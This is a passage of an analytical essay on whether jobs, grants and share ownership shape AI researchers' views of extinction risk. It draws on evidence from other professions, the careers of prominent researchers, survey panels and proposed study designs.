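The gap in compassion between economics students and students in other subjects was there from the first year and hardly changed. The gap in beliefs about benefits was small in the first year and grew to 22 points. About half of that growth came from students in other subjects becoming less likely to agree, so any influence may not have come only from economics.

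Espín and colleagues didn't follow individuals, so the result might reflect sceptical economics students dropping out. They acknowledge that the students may also have been expressing support for free markets rather than a belief about human motives. I therefore treat the result as a plausible hypothesis. The hypothesis matters for AI risk because an extinction estimate is a belief about what will happen. If teaching and workplaces change beliefs more easily than generosity, the donation records from Zurich are a poor guide to how much an employer can change a researcher's estimate.

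Two studies with more control over what students experienced did find influence. Frey and Meier cite a Canadian experiment by Blais and Young, in which a 10- to 12-minute talk about an economic theory of voting reduced students' turnout at a national election by 7 percentage points. The theory implies that voting is hardly worth the trouble, since one vote almost never decides an election. Algan and colleagues (2015) studied a university that assigned first-year students to tutorial groups at random, so students couldn't choose groupmates who shared their politics. The political views of students in the same group began to converge within six months.

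### Legislators who no longer need donors

American politicians tend to vote the way their donors want. Donors might be buying votes, or they might be supporting politicians who already agree with them. In *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?*, Bronars and Lott (1997) tried to find out which by studying members of the House of Representatives who were about to retire. A retiring member has no further campaign to pay for. If donations had been keeping her from voting by her own opinions, her votes should move closer to those opinions in her last term. If donors had chosen her because she agreed with them, her votes should stay the same.

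Bronars and Lott's main sample was 661 members who served at least two terms between 1977 and 1990, of whom 91 retired. Among retiring members who had been receiving money from trade unions' political committees, average union donations fell from $20,200 in their second-to-last term to $3,300 in their last, in 1982 dollars. Corporate donations fell by a similar proportion. They compared how recipients' votes changed between those two terms with how votes changed among members who had never taken money from the same interest group.

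The retiring members didn't significantly change how they voted, which suggests that donors had mostly supported politicians who already agreed with them. But earlier work by Lott found that members vote less often in their last term. They seem to lose a reason to turn up but keep their opinions. Money might likewise affect how often an AI researcher speaks about risk more than which side she takes.

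The test has at least two weaknesses. In a typical term, 98% of continuing members took corporate money and 89% took union money, so there were few members without such money to compare them with. Some retiring members may also have wanted a job from a former donor. Bronars and Lott check for this by looking at what members and their children did afterwards.

A bigger problem is that the test can detect only influence that ends when the money stops. Suppose a legislator with no opinion on trade accepts donations from steel companies, spends ten years defending tariffs, and comes to believe in them. Her votes won't change when she retires, even though the donations shaped them.

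### Doctors who accept payments from drug companies

The best evidence that money changes professional behaviour comes from medicine. Drug companies buy meals for doctors and pay some of them to give talks or advice. Doctors who accept these meals or payments prescribe more of the companies' drugs, but the companies also have reason to seek out doctors who already prescribe them.

Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) linked American records of these payments to prescriptions under Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. They compared each doctor's prescriptions of a drug before and after a payment from its maker. Doctors prescribed more of the drug in the months after the payment, though their prescriptions had not been rising faster than those of unpaid doctors beforehand. This makes it unlikely that companies were choosing doctors whose enthusiasm for the drug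 was already growing. Companies may still have picked doctors who already prescribed a lot of it, but that wouldn't explain a rise after the payment.

After a payment, doctors prescribed slightly less effective drugs on average, but the difference was probably too small to matter to patients. Carey and her colleagues also found that when major drugs lost their patents and cheaper copies appeared, doctors who had accepted money from the original maker switched their patients to the copies as quickly as other doctors did. The payments seem to have affected choices between similar drugs without making doctors unconditionally loyal to a company.

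Prescriptions are also a measure of behaviour, so the study can't show what doctors believed. A sales representative might have persuaded them that the drug was better, told them something useful about it, or just reminded them that it existed.

### Why the results differ

| Group | What researchers measured | Evidence of selection | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologists and nuclear scientists | Judgements of risk, once | Possible: the gap extends to hazards unrelated to work | Possible: views often suit the employer |
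| Economics students | Donations, games and opinions | Strong, from before the first lecture | Little on generosity, some on beliefs |
| Retiring legislators | Votes before and after donations fell | Fairly strong | None found, but lasting influence would be invisible |
| Doctors | Prescriptions before and after payments | Likely, since companies choose whom to pay | Clear but small |

Researchers found influence among doctors but not among legislators, and the size of the payments doesn't explain the difference. Many doctors got only a meal, while an interest group could legally give a candidate $10,000 in each two-year cycle. Frequent contact may matter more, because a sales representative who visits regularly can keep bringing the conversation back to one drug.

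Public commitment probably matters too. A legislator who changes sides has to explain herself to voters and opponents who can look up her record, while a doctor can switch between similar drugs without anybody noticing and may have had no strong opinion to begin with. If payments mainly sway doctors who have no strong opinion, that would also explain why they didn't stop doctors from switching to cheaper copies, since the case for the same drug at a lower price is obvious.

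Clear feedback should weaken influence, though none of these studies tests that directly. Influence on doctors appeared in choices where their own experience could correct them least. A doctor would soon notice if a drug did nothing, but would find it much harder to notice if it worked slightly less well than its rival, because patients differ and many recover or get worse for other reasons.

The results may also differ because the studies used different methods. The study of doctors measured behavior after payments began, while the study of legislators measured it after contributions stopped. If money changes people's minds permanently, only the first design will detect it. The study of doctors also covered a huge number of prescriptions, enough to detect a small effect that a study of 91 retiring politicians would miss. With so few studies and so many differences between them, nobody can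 say with confidence which difference matters most.

### From prescriptions to extinction estimates

Researchers can count votes, donations and prescriptions, but an AI researcher's estimate of extinction risk is only a statement, and there is no record to check it against. Even people's answers to simple questions about their own behaviour can differ from the records. When Frey and Meier surveyed the Zurich students anonymously, 73% said they gave to the funds, but the records put the figure at 68%. Some students may have lied, or generous students may have been more likely to reply.

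Extinction estimates also depend far more on judgement. In the review *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Paul Slovic argues that values influence scientists' views particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. In the British toxicology survey, respondents read a summary of four animal studies of one chemical and rated the evidence in each that it caused cancer. Only 8 of the 312 agreed with the official American panel on all four. If specialists disagree this much about results from rats and mice, AI researchers have even more room to disagree about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

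That room for disagreement could strengthen both selection and influence. Researchers can hold very different views for years without the evidence settling the question, which gives them a reason to choose different employers. A researcher who is unsure whether the risk is 5% or 15% can also move towards her colleagues' view without contradicting anything she knows. The toxicologists are therefore probably a better guide to AI than the Zurich donors, even though the Zurich study separated selection from influence much better.

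But AI companies may influence their researchers' views differently than chemical companies do. Chemical companies gain if people think chemicals are safe, and their toxicologists were less worried than academics about most hazards. In 2023, AI researchers at companies gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as academics. Several leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe, so an employee who wants to agree with her employer could become either more or less worried about AI.

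The economics studies could underestimate how much a job changes people's views. A student in one course can spend the evening with friends who study history, while an AI researcher may spend years with the same colleagues, depend on one employer for her income and hold shares in it. But she also chose that employer more deliberately than most doctors choose to accept a free lunch, so self-selection could explain more of her views too.

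If the contrast between doctors and legislators carries over to AI, funding should have the most influence among newcomers without a settled view, and on narrow questions that few outsiders will check. A lab employee who is well known for putting the chance of extinction at 20% might never change that estimate, but might become more willing each year to accept that the next model is safe enough to release.

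## AI researchers' views before and after they changed jobs or funding

Most of the best-known AI researchers who changed employers already held their views on AI risk before they moved. This counts against the idea that their new employers gave them those views, but a few famous people aren't a representative sample of thousands of researchers. Some AI researchers have been surveyed twice, but the published comparisons report results for whole groups and don't separate people who changed jobs from people who stayed.

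### Worried before they moved

In 2013, Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky took part in a discussion about superintelligence and the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares's nonprofit. Amodei went on to shape a frontier lab, and Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which became the largest safety funder. They were therefore debating the danger before either organisation existed.

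By July 2017, Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. In a podcast interview that Alexander quotes, he said the team was himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared that companies would race to build powerful AI and neglect safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. Alexander says that Amodei went on to lead a pro-safety faction at OpenAI, which usually lost to colleagues who put business first. He evidently kept this worry even though it caused him trouble at work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review, lists his estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI as 10% to 25%.

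Paul Christiano had written a great deal about AI safety by 2017. He left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. He was clearly worried before he left, but without an equally precise figure from his time at OpenAI, it is harder to say whether his estimate rose afterwards.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI risk at nonprofits before he joined OpenAI in 2022. In June 2024, soon after he left, the New York Times reported that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Alexander's figure from two years later, about 80%, is for the chance of AI killing everyone. His new job may have contributed to the rise, but AI also advanced a great deal in those two years.

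Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction, from a safety funder to a lab. While at Open Philanthropy, he wrote a 2021 report that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised this to more than 10%. When he announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, so he had not persuaded himself that the work was safe before accepting the job. But the job had not yet had much time to affect his views, and only later statements could show whether it did.

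Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before the company went public, and probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. According to Alexander, he left because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". His shares gave him a reason to stay, so they can't explain why he left. But his resignation doesn't show whether he was already this worried when he joined or became so because of something he saw there.

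### Changing one's mind first, or without moving

Geoffrey Hinton spent ten years at Google. By his own account, he changed his mind about AI risk in early 2023, while he still worked there, after concluding that digital systems might already learn better than brains do. He was 75 and ready to retire when he resigned that spring, and he said he also wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google.

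Hinton became more worried about AI before he left Google, and leaving seems mainly to have changed how freely he could speak. A study that compared his public statements from 2022 and 2024 would find a large rise in worry around the time he left, and might wrongly attribute it to his independence from Google. Working there may even have added to his worry, since it gave him an early look at strong language models.

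Yoshua Bengio became much more worried at about the same time without changing employer. Since a researcher can change his mind this much without a new job, a similar change in someone who did move isn't enough to show that the new employer caused it. Canada and Germany committed their $200 million to Bengio's nonprofit more than three years after he changed his mind, so the grant can't explain the change, though it could make it harder for him to change back.

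### Unworried on both sides of a move

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start his own company. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, published a few months earlier, put his estimate of the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%. In October 2026 Alexander described him as still not worried. The move doesn't seem to have affected his view, but it was a weak test because he went from one AI company to another.

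The founders of Mechanize are a better test of whether safety funding influences researchers' views. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI in 2025 to start the company, which aims to automate as much of the world's work as possible. Barnett had argued publicly against an indefinite pause in AI development in September 2023, while he was at Epoch, which depended heavily on funding from Open Philanthropy. If safety funding made researchers more alarmed about AI, Epoch's staff might have been expected to favour slowing down. Barnett seems to have held a view that suited Mechanize before he co-founded it.

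| Person | Before | Move | After | Mechanism it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Discussed the danger of superintelligence in 2013 | Entered the AI industry, then co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | 10–25% | Self-selection on a long-held view |
| Christiano | Already working on AI safety | Left OpenAI for a nonprofit, 2021 | About 50% | Self-selection on a long-held view |
| Kokotajlo | Already working on AI risk | Joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024 | 70%, later about 80% | Self-selection on a long-held view |
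| Carlsmith | Above 10% | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, 2025 | Double digits on joining | Self-selection, but too early to see influence |
| Coxon | Unclear | Left Anthropic, 2026 | Publicly alarmed | Self-selection, or speaking more freely |
| Hinton | Changed his mind in early 2023 | Left Google, 2023 | 10–20% | Change of mind first, then speaking more freely |
| Bengio | Played down the danger | None | 20% | Learning, without a move |
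| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Left Meta for his own company, 2025 | Still not worried | Self-selection on a long-held view |
| Barnett | Argued against an indefinite pause in 2023 | Left Epoch AI to co-found Mechanize, 2025 | Building a company to automate work | Self-selection on a long-held view |

None of these people clearly adopted a new employer's view after arriving. That is some evidence against a strong influence of funding on prominent researchers, but these are also the people least likely to be influenced. Most had defended a position in public for years, and the studies of doctors and legislators suggest that money has more effect on people without settled views. A young researcher who joined a lab with no opinion about extinction and absorbed one from colleagues wouldn't appear in the table, because nobody would have interviewed them beforehand.

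News coverage also favours dramatic departures. Suppose 60 people leave labs in a year, of whom 20 became more worried while working there, 20 became less worried and 20 didn't change their views. If ten of the 20 who became more worried give interviews, but only one of the other 40 does, ten of the 11 interviews will be with people who became more worried. Readers could conclude that working at a lab tends to make people more worried, even though just as many became less worried.

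### Testing Alexander's argument

Alexander uses several of these careers to argue that AI companies aren't inventing their warnings. He says that experts outside the companies are as concerned as those inside, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that a plot to profit from fear would be stupid.

For the first claim, Alexander relies partly on AI Impacts' 2024 survey. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Most of them were academics, so company salaries can't explain such widespread concern. But to show that academics and company researchers are equally concerned, Alexander also needs a figure for company researchers. The equal medians in the 2023 survey are better support, though "industry" there includes many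 people who have never worked at a frontier lab.

His individual examples are weaker. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but says in the same paragraph that Hinton quit a job at Google. Hinton gave most of his warnings after he became independent, but he had formed the view behind them before then. Christiano, Kokotajlo and Coxon had worked at labs too. Their cases show that lab employees can be alarmed without being paid to sound alarmed, sometimes at great personal sacrifice, but not what people who never worked at a lab believe.

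Alexander's claim about the leaders is stronger. The 2013 transcript is better evidence of where Amodei's worry came from than a survey of current employees would be, because it predates the money.

However, the evidence covers only Amodei's belief that AI is dangerous. His company has more at stake in his views on what people should do about the danger, which the evidence doesn't cover. In 2017 he hoped to make AI developers cooperate instead of racing, but four years later he co-founded another developer. A transcript from 2013 is consistent with two explanations for that decision. He may have concluded, for good reasons, that a cautious company at the frontier would make the race safer. He may also have found that conclusion easier to accept because it let him build the technology he cared about.

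Some critics make a different accusation. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called his proposed solutions "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was restraining its own work. Someone could accept everything Alexander says about 2013 and still agree with Legum. To answer Legum, Alexander would need evidence about remedies, such as proposals that Amodei made before founding Anthropic and still supports now that they would cost the company money. The 2017 interview is some evidence of this kind, since Amodei favoured cooperation between developers then and still does.

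Anthropic's founders were worried about AI risk before they started the company, but this doesn't show that their staff were worried before joining. Nearly all of its 5,300 employees joined after it was founded. Some were already worried, but others may have become worried because their managers and colleagues were, in which case the company would have caused their concern. Testing this would require statements that ordinary employees made before they joined.

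Alexander's remaining claim, that a corporate plot would be stupid, matters less here because funding influence doesn't require a plot. An employee can come to believe something convenient without anybody planning it, even something that turns out to be bad for the company.

### Surveys that returned to the same people

AI Impacts has asked almost identical survey questions since 2016, but Grace says the team compiles a new list of invited authors each time. The surveys are therefore a repeated cross-section and can't be used to track anyone from one job to the next.

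The series may still contain a small accidental panel. Researchers who publish every year will have received several invitations, and Grace presumes that some remember taking an earlier survey. If the team kept a way to link their answers, it could compare those who changed sector with those who didn't, though the numbers would be small. If 200 people had answered both the 2022 and 2023 surveys and 5% had changed sector in between, the team would have ten movers to study.

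*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) linked some researchers' answers from 2016 and 2019. In 2019, the team wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey and got 84 replies. AI Impacts' question about five long-run outcomes was answered by 68 people in both years.

To compare the years, Zhang and colleagues gave each outcome a value, from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad", and calculated

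score = 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₄ − 2*p*₅

where *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the probabilities of the outcomes from best to worst. (The neutral outcome, *p*₃, counts as zero.) The average score was 0.478 in 2016 and fell by only 0.006 over the next three years. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.19 to +0.17.

Many individuals must still have become noticeably more hopeful or more worried, but these changes cancelled out. The published standard error implies that the changes in people's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.76. A person's score would fall by that much if they moved 19 percentage points of probability from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Some of the changes probably came from careless or hurried answers, but a new job could explain others.

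In their published comparison, Zhang and colleagues treat the 68 people as one group. They report the panel's gender, citations, the year people started their doctorates and where they took their first degrees, but not employers or funders. They could probably add employers, because they looked up workplaces online for a separate sample in the same study. Anyone with access to the names could look up where each of the 68 worked in 2016 and 2019.

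The panel would be useful mainly as a trial run. If 5% of researchers change sector each year, it would contain about eleven movers. It could reliably detect the effect of a move only if that effect were at least as large as shifting about 18 percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the worst. The panel also would not cover the period since ChatGPT's release, which includes most of the growth of frontier labs and safety funding.

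The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more promising because it surveys its members every month. In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered its questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) groups them as 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

These categories mix occupations with employers. A computer scientist might work at a university or be funded by a safety grant, and an economist who joins OpenAI might still be counted as an economist. To study movers, researchers would need to ask panel members every few months who employs them and who funds their work. If 5% of the 277 experts changed sector each year, the panel would gain about 14 movers a year. At that rate, it would take roughly six years to reach the 85 movers that might be needed to detect a moderate effect.

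LEAP's repeated question was also about the size of AI's impact, not whether it would be good or bad. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered it twice, nine months apart, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level on a ten-level scale and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The institute reports these changes for experts and superforecasters but not by employer. In spring 2026 it also asked whether AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, and 57.5% of experts said yes. Asking the same experts this question again would be a better way to study worry about AI, and also asking them to estimate the risk of extinction would be better still.

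Other studies record where people work but do not follow them when they change jobs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts deliberately recruited from universities, governments, companies and civil society. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants usually see the group's answers and are then asked to reconsider their own. It could serve as a baseline for participants who later change jobs, although its questions covered harm over only the next five years.

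For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven current employees of frontier labs, four former ones and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

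This could mean that lab staff had seen better evidence, that people who already expected rapid progress had joined labs, or that working at a lab had led them to expect it. The four former employees were interviewed only once each, so their answers can't show which explanation is right. Even if all four had agreed with the academics, they might have left the labs because they were already sceptical. The team could now interview all 25 people again and ask whether they have changed jobs.

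### The collapse of FTX

A change in funding is more informative when the researchers didn't choose it. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had committed well over $100 million that year to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes, and could no longer pay many of the grants it had promised. The grantees lost this money for reasons unrelated to their views on AI.

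If the grants had been keeping grantees' estimates of AI risk high, those estimates should have fallen compared with those of similar researchers whom Open Philanthropy funded. If grantees had only been exaggerating for their funder, the estimates should have fallen quickly among those who left the field, while those who applied to another safety funder would still have had a reason to sound worried. If self-selection explained grantees' views, their estimates shouldn't have changed much, and many should have tried to continue the work with less money.

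If funders shape the field by selecting whom to support, FTX's collapse should have changed who remained in it. Open Philanthropy became even more dominant afterwards, so researchers whom FTX had liked and Open Philanthropy didn't would have struggled to find new support. The average view of funded researchers could then have moved towards the views Open Philanthropy favoured without anyone changing their mind.

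A comparison group is essential because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and many people became more worried about AI in the following months. Suppose former FTX grantees' estimates of AI risk rose from 20% to 23% over the next year, while those of Open Philanthropy's grantees rose from 20% to 28%. The comparison would suggest that losing a grant lowered estimates by 5 points, whereas the FTX group alone would suggest that it raised them by 3.

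The AI Impacts surveys ran in the summer of 2022 and October 2023, before and after FTX collapsed, which is almost ideal timing for a comparison. But their published results don't identify FTX grantees, who would be a tiny part of the sample anyway. Grant applications from before the collapse might be a better baseline, if applicants stated how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

The applicants also knew what their funder believed. In September 2022 the Future Fund published an estimate that, if advanced AI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. The fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change this estimate substantially in either direction. Applicants who wanted to please the fund could match its estimate, but sceptics could also hope to be paid for disagreeing. FTX is therefore a weaker test of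 pressure to sound alarmed than a funder that rewarded only worried people would be.

### Anthropic's share offering

Many Anthropic employees became rich on paper when the company went public in November 2026, and they had little control over the exact timing. But they already owned the shares and could roughly guess their value from earlier sales to investors. If wealth affects their beliefs, some of the effect probably came before the offering.

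The date when employees can first sell their shares may be more useful. Companies that go public usually make staff wait several months, so that their sales don't flood the market. A law that slowed AI development would cost an employee much less once she had sold, so if the shares had been making her oppose such a law, her opposition should weaken after the sale. But an unchanged opinion wouldn't prove that the shares had never mattered, because Israeli investors kept most of their new political views long after their shares were gone.

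Researchers can also compare employees who own very different amounts of stock. For example, two engineers might do the same work, but one joined in 2022 and has shares worth $20 million, while the other joined in 2025 and has shares worth $400,000. The early recruit might be more worried about AI risk simply because a tiny company with a reputation for caution attracted worried people. But if large shareholders' views change much more than small shareholders' views when both become free to sell, their different reasons for joining are less likely to explain the gap.

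Money could also make employees more outspoken. Someone with $10 million can afford to resign or offend her employer, so public criticism might rise after employees sell even if their anonymous answers stay the same. A wave of resignations would also lower the average level of worry inside the company if the most worried employees had been waiting for their money. Each resignation would be weaker evidence of conviction than Coxon's, because leaving would cost less.

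The offering should affect nonprofits too, as employees begin to give their money away. If donors influence the people they fund, groups that receive a lot of Anthropic money should come to view Anthropic more favorably than METR does, since METR doesn't accept company money. Their estimates of extinction risk might not change, because many of the donors are worried about extinction themselves. Researchers who study this should therefore ask about Anthropic's conduct and about laws that would restrict it.

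The public record gives only a rough baseline for Anthropic employees' views before the share offering. *Pacing the Frontier* has 533 signatures from Anthropic employees, but an employee could sign it and still oppose any law that would lower the share price. An anonymous survey taken before staff can sell their shares would give a much better baseline, and it can't be done retroactively.

### A study of public statements

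Researchers could study past job moves now, without waiting years for a new panel, by combining dated public statements with employment records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did something similar for forecasts of AI's abilities, comparing 18 months of progress with what different groups had predicted. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This suggests the leaders knew something useful about how fast AI was improving. Nobody can check their extinction estimates in the same way, so a study of risk views would have to measure how those views changed instead of how accurate they were.

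It might work as follows:

1. Choose the people before looking at their opinions. The list could include everyone who published at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021 and 2022, plus everyone with a grant from a major safety funder in those years.
2. Reconstruct where each person worked and who funded them, using the affiliations and acknowledgements on their papers, professional profiles and published lists of grants.
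3. Collect what they said about AI risk in essays, interviews, talks and open letters, with the date of each statement.
4. Have coders rate each statement separately for how dangerous the speaker thinks AI is, how well the speaker thinks particular companies behave, and which remedies the speaker supports. The coders shouldn't know who made the statement, when, or for whom the person worked.
5. Compare changes among people who moved with changes among similar people who stayed, and check whether the movers' views were already changing before they left.

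Rating a person's views on danger and remedies separately matters because one can change without the other. Someone who joins a lab might still put the risk at 20% but stop supporting a pause. A single score for "concern" could miss that change.

The worst problem with comparing views before and after a move is that most researchers never say anything in public about extinction, and those who do often begin when they resign. Suppose 50 people who have never spoken publicly about it leave labs, and ten of them publish alarmed essays as they go. A study would have ten statements from after a move and none from before, so it couldn't measure any change in their views. The lack of earlier warnings could also look like a lack of earlier worry.

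Open letters are useful because many people can state a view on the same date. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Researchers could check which signers later changed jobs and whether they also signed the July 2026 statement. But the two statements asked for different things, and only employees of frontier companies could sign the second, so someone who had left a lab for a nonprofit would be missing from it however worried she was.

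Even explicit numbers are hard to compare. In April 2023 Christiano published a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He has also spoken of a 50/50 chance of doom. A coder who used 22% from one year and 50% from another would record a 28-point rise caused only by the change of question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 46% for him and warns that people's definitions of doom vary. It lists 10–20% for Hinton, while Alexander quotes him as saying "between 10% and 50%". Such lists help in finding statements, but the study would need each statement's original wording and date.

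For statements without numbers, at least two people should rate each one independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is how often they agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If two coders agree on 85% of statements and each calls 70% of them "worried", chance alone would produce agreement on 58%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. That is decent agreement, but the remaining errors could hide a small effect of changing jobs.

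Hiding the speaker's employer from the coders would also be difficult. A statement that begins "at Anthropic, we believe" reveals its source, and an experienced coder may recognise a famous essay even with the names removed. The researchers could remove the obvious clues and then ask the coders to guess each speaker's employer. If the coders guessed right much more often than chance, their expectations of lab employees or safety grantees might have influenced their ratings.

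Employment records also have gaps. Among the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' main survey in 2019, 80% worked in academia and 35% in industry, so at least 15% did both. If a professor goes from one day a week at Google to four, her main source of income changes but her list of employers stays the same. Detecting the change would require the share of her time or pay that comes from each employer, which is rarely public. Grants are just as hard to track, because the money may go to a university and the researcher's profile may never mention the funder.

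The researchers would probably use an AI model for much of the coding, because people would take a long time to read tens of thousands of statements. Field and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to sort parts of their interviews into categories. Using Claude to study whether Anthropic's money affects what people say about Anthropic would raise the same suspicion of bias that the study was meant to test. The researchers could use models from several companies and have people check a random sample of the ratings, especially those on which the models disagreed.
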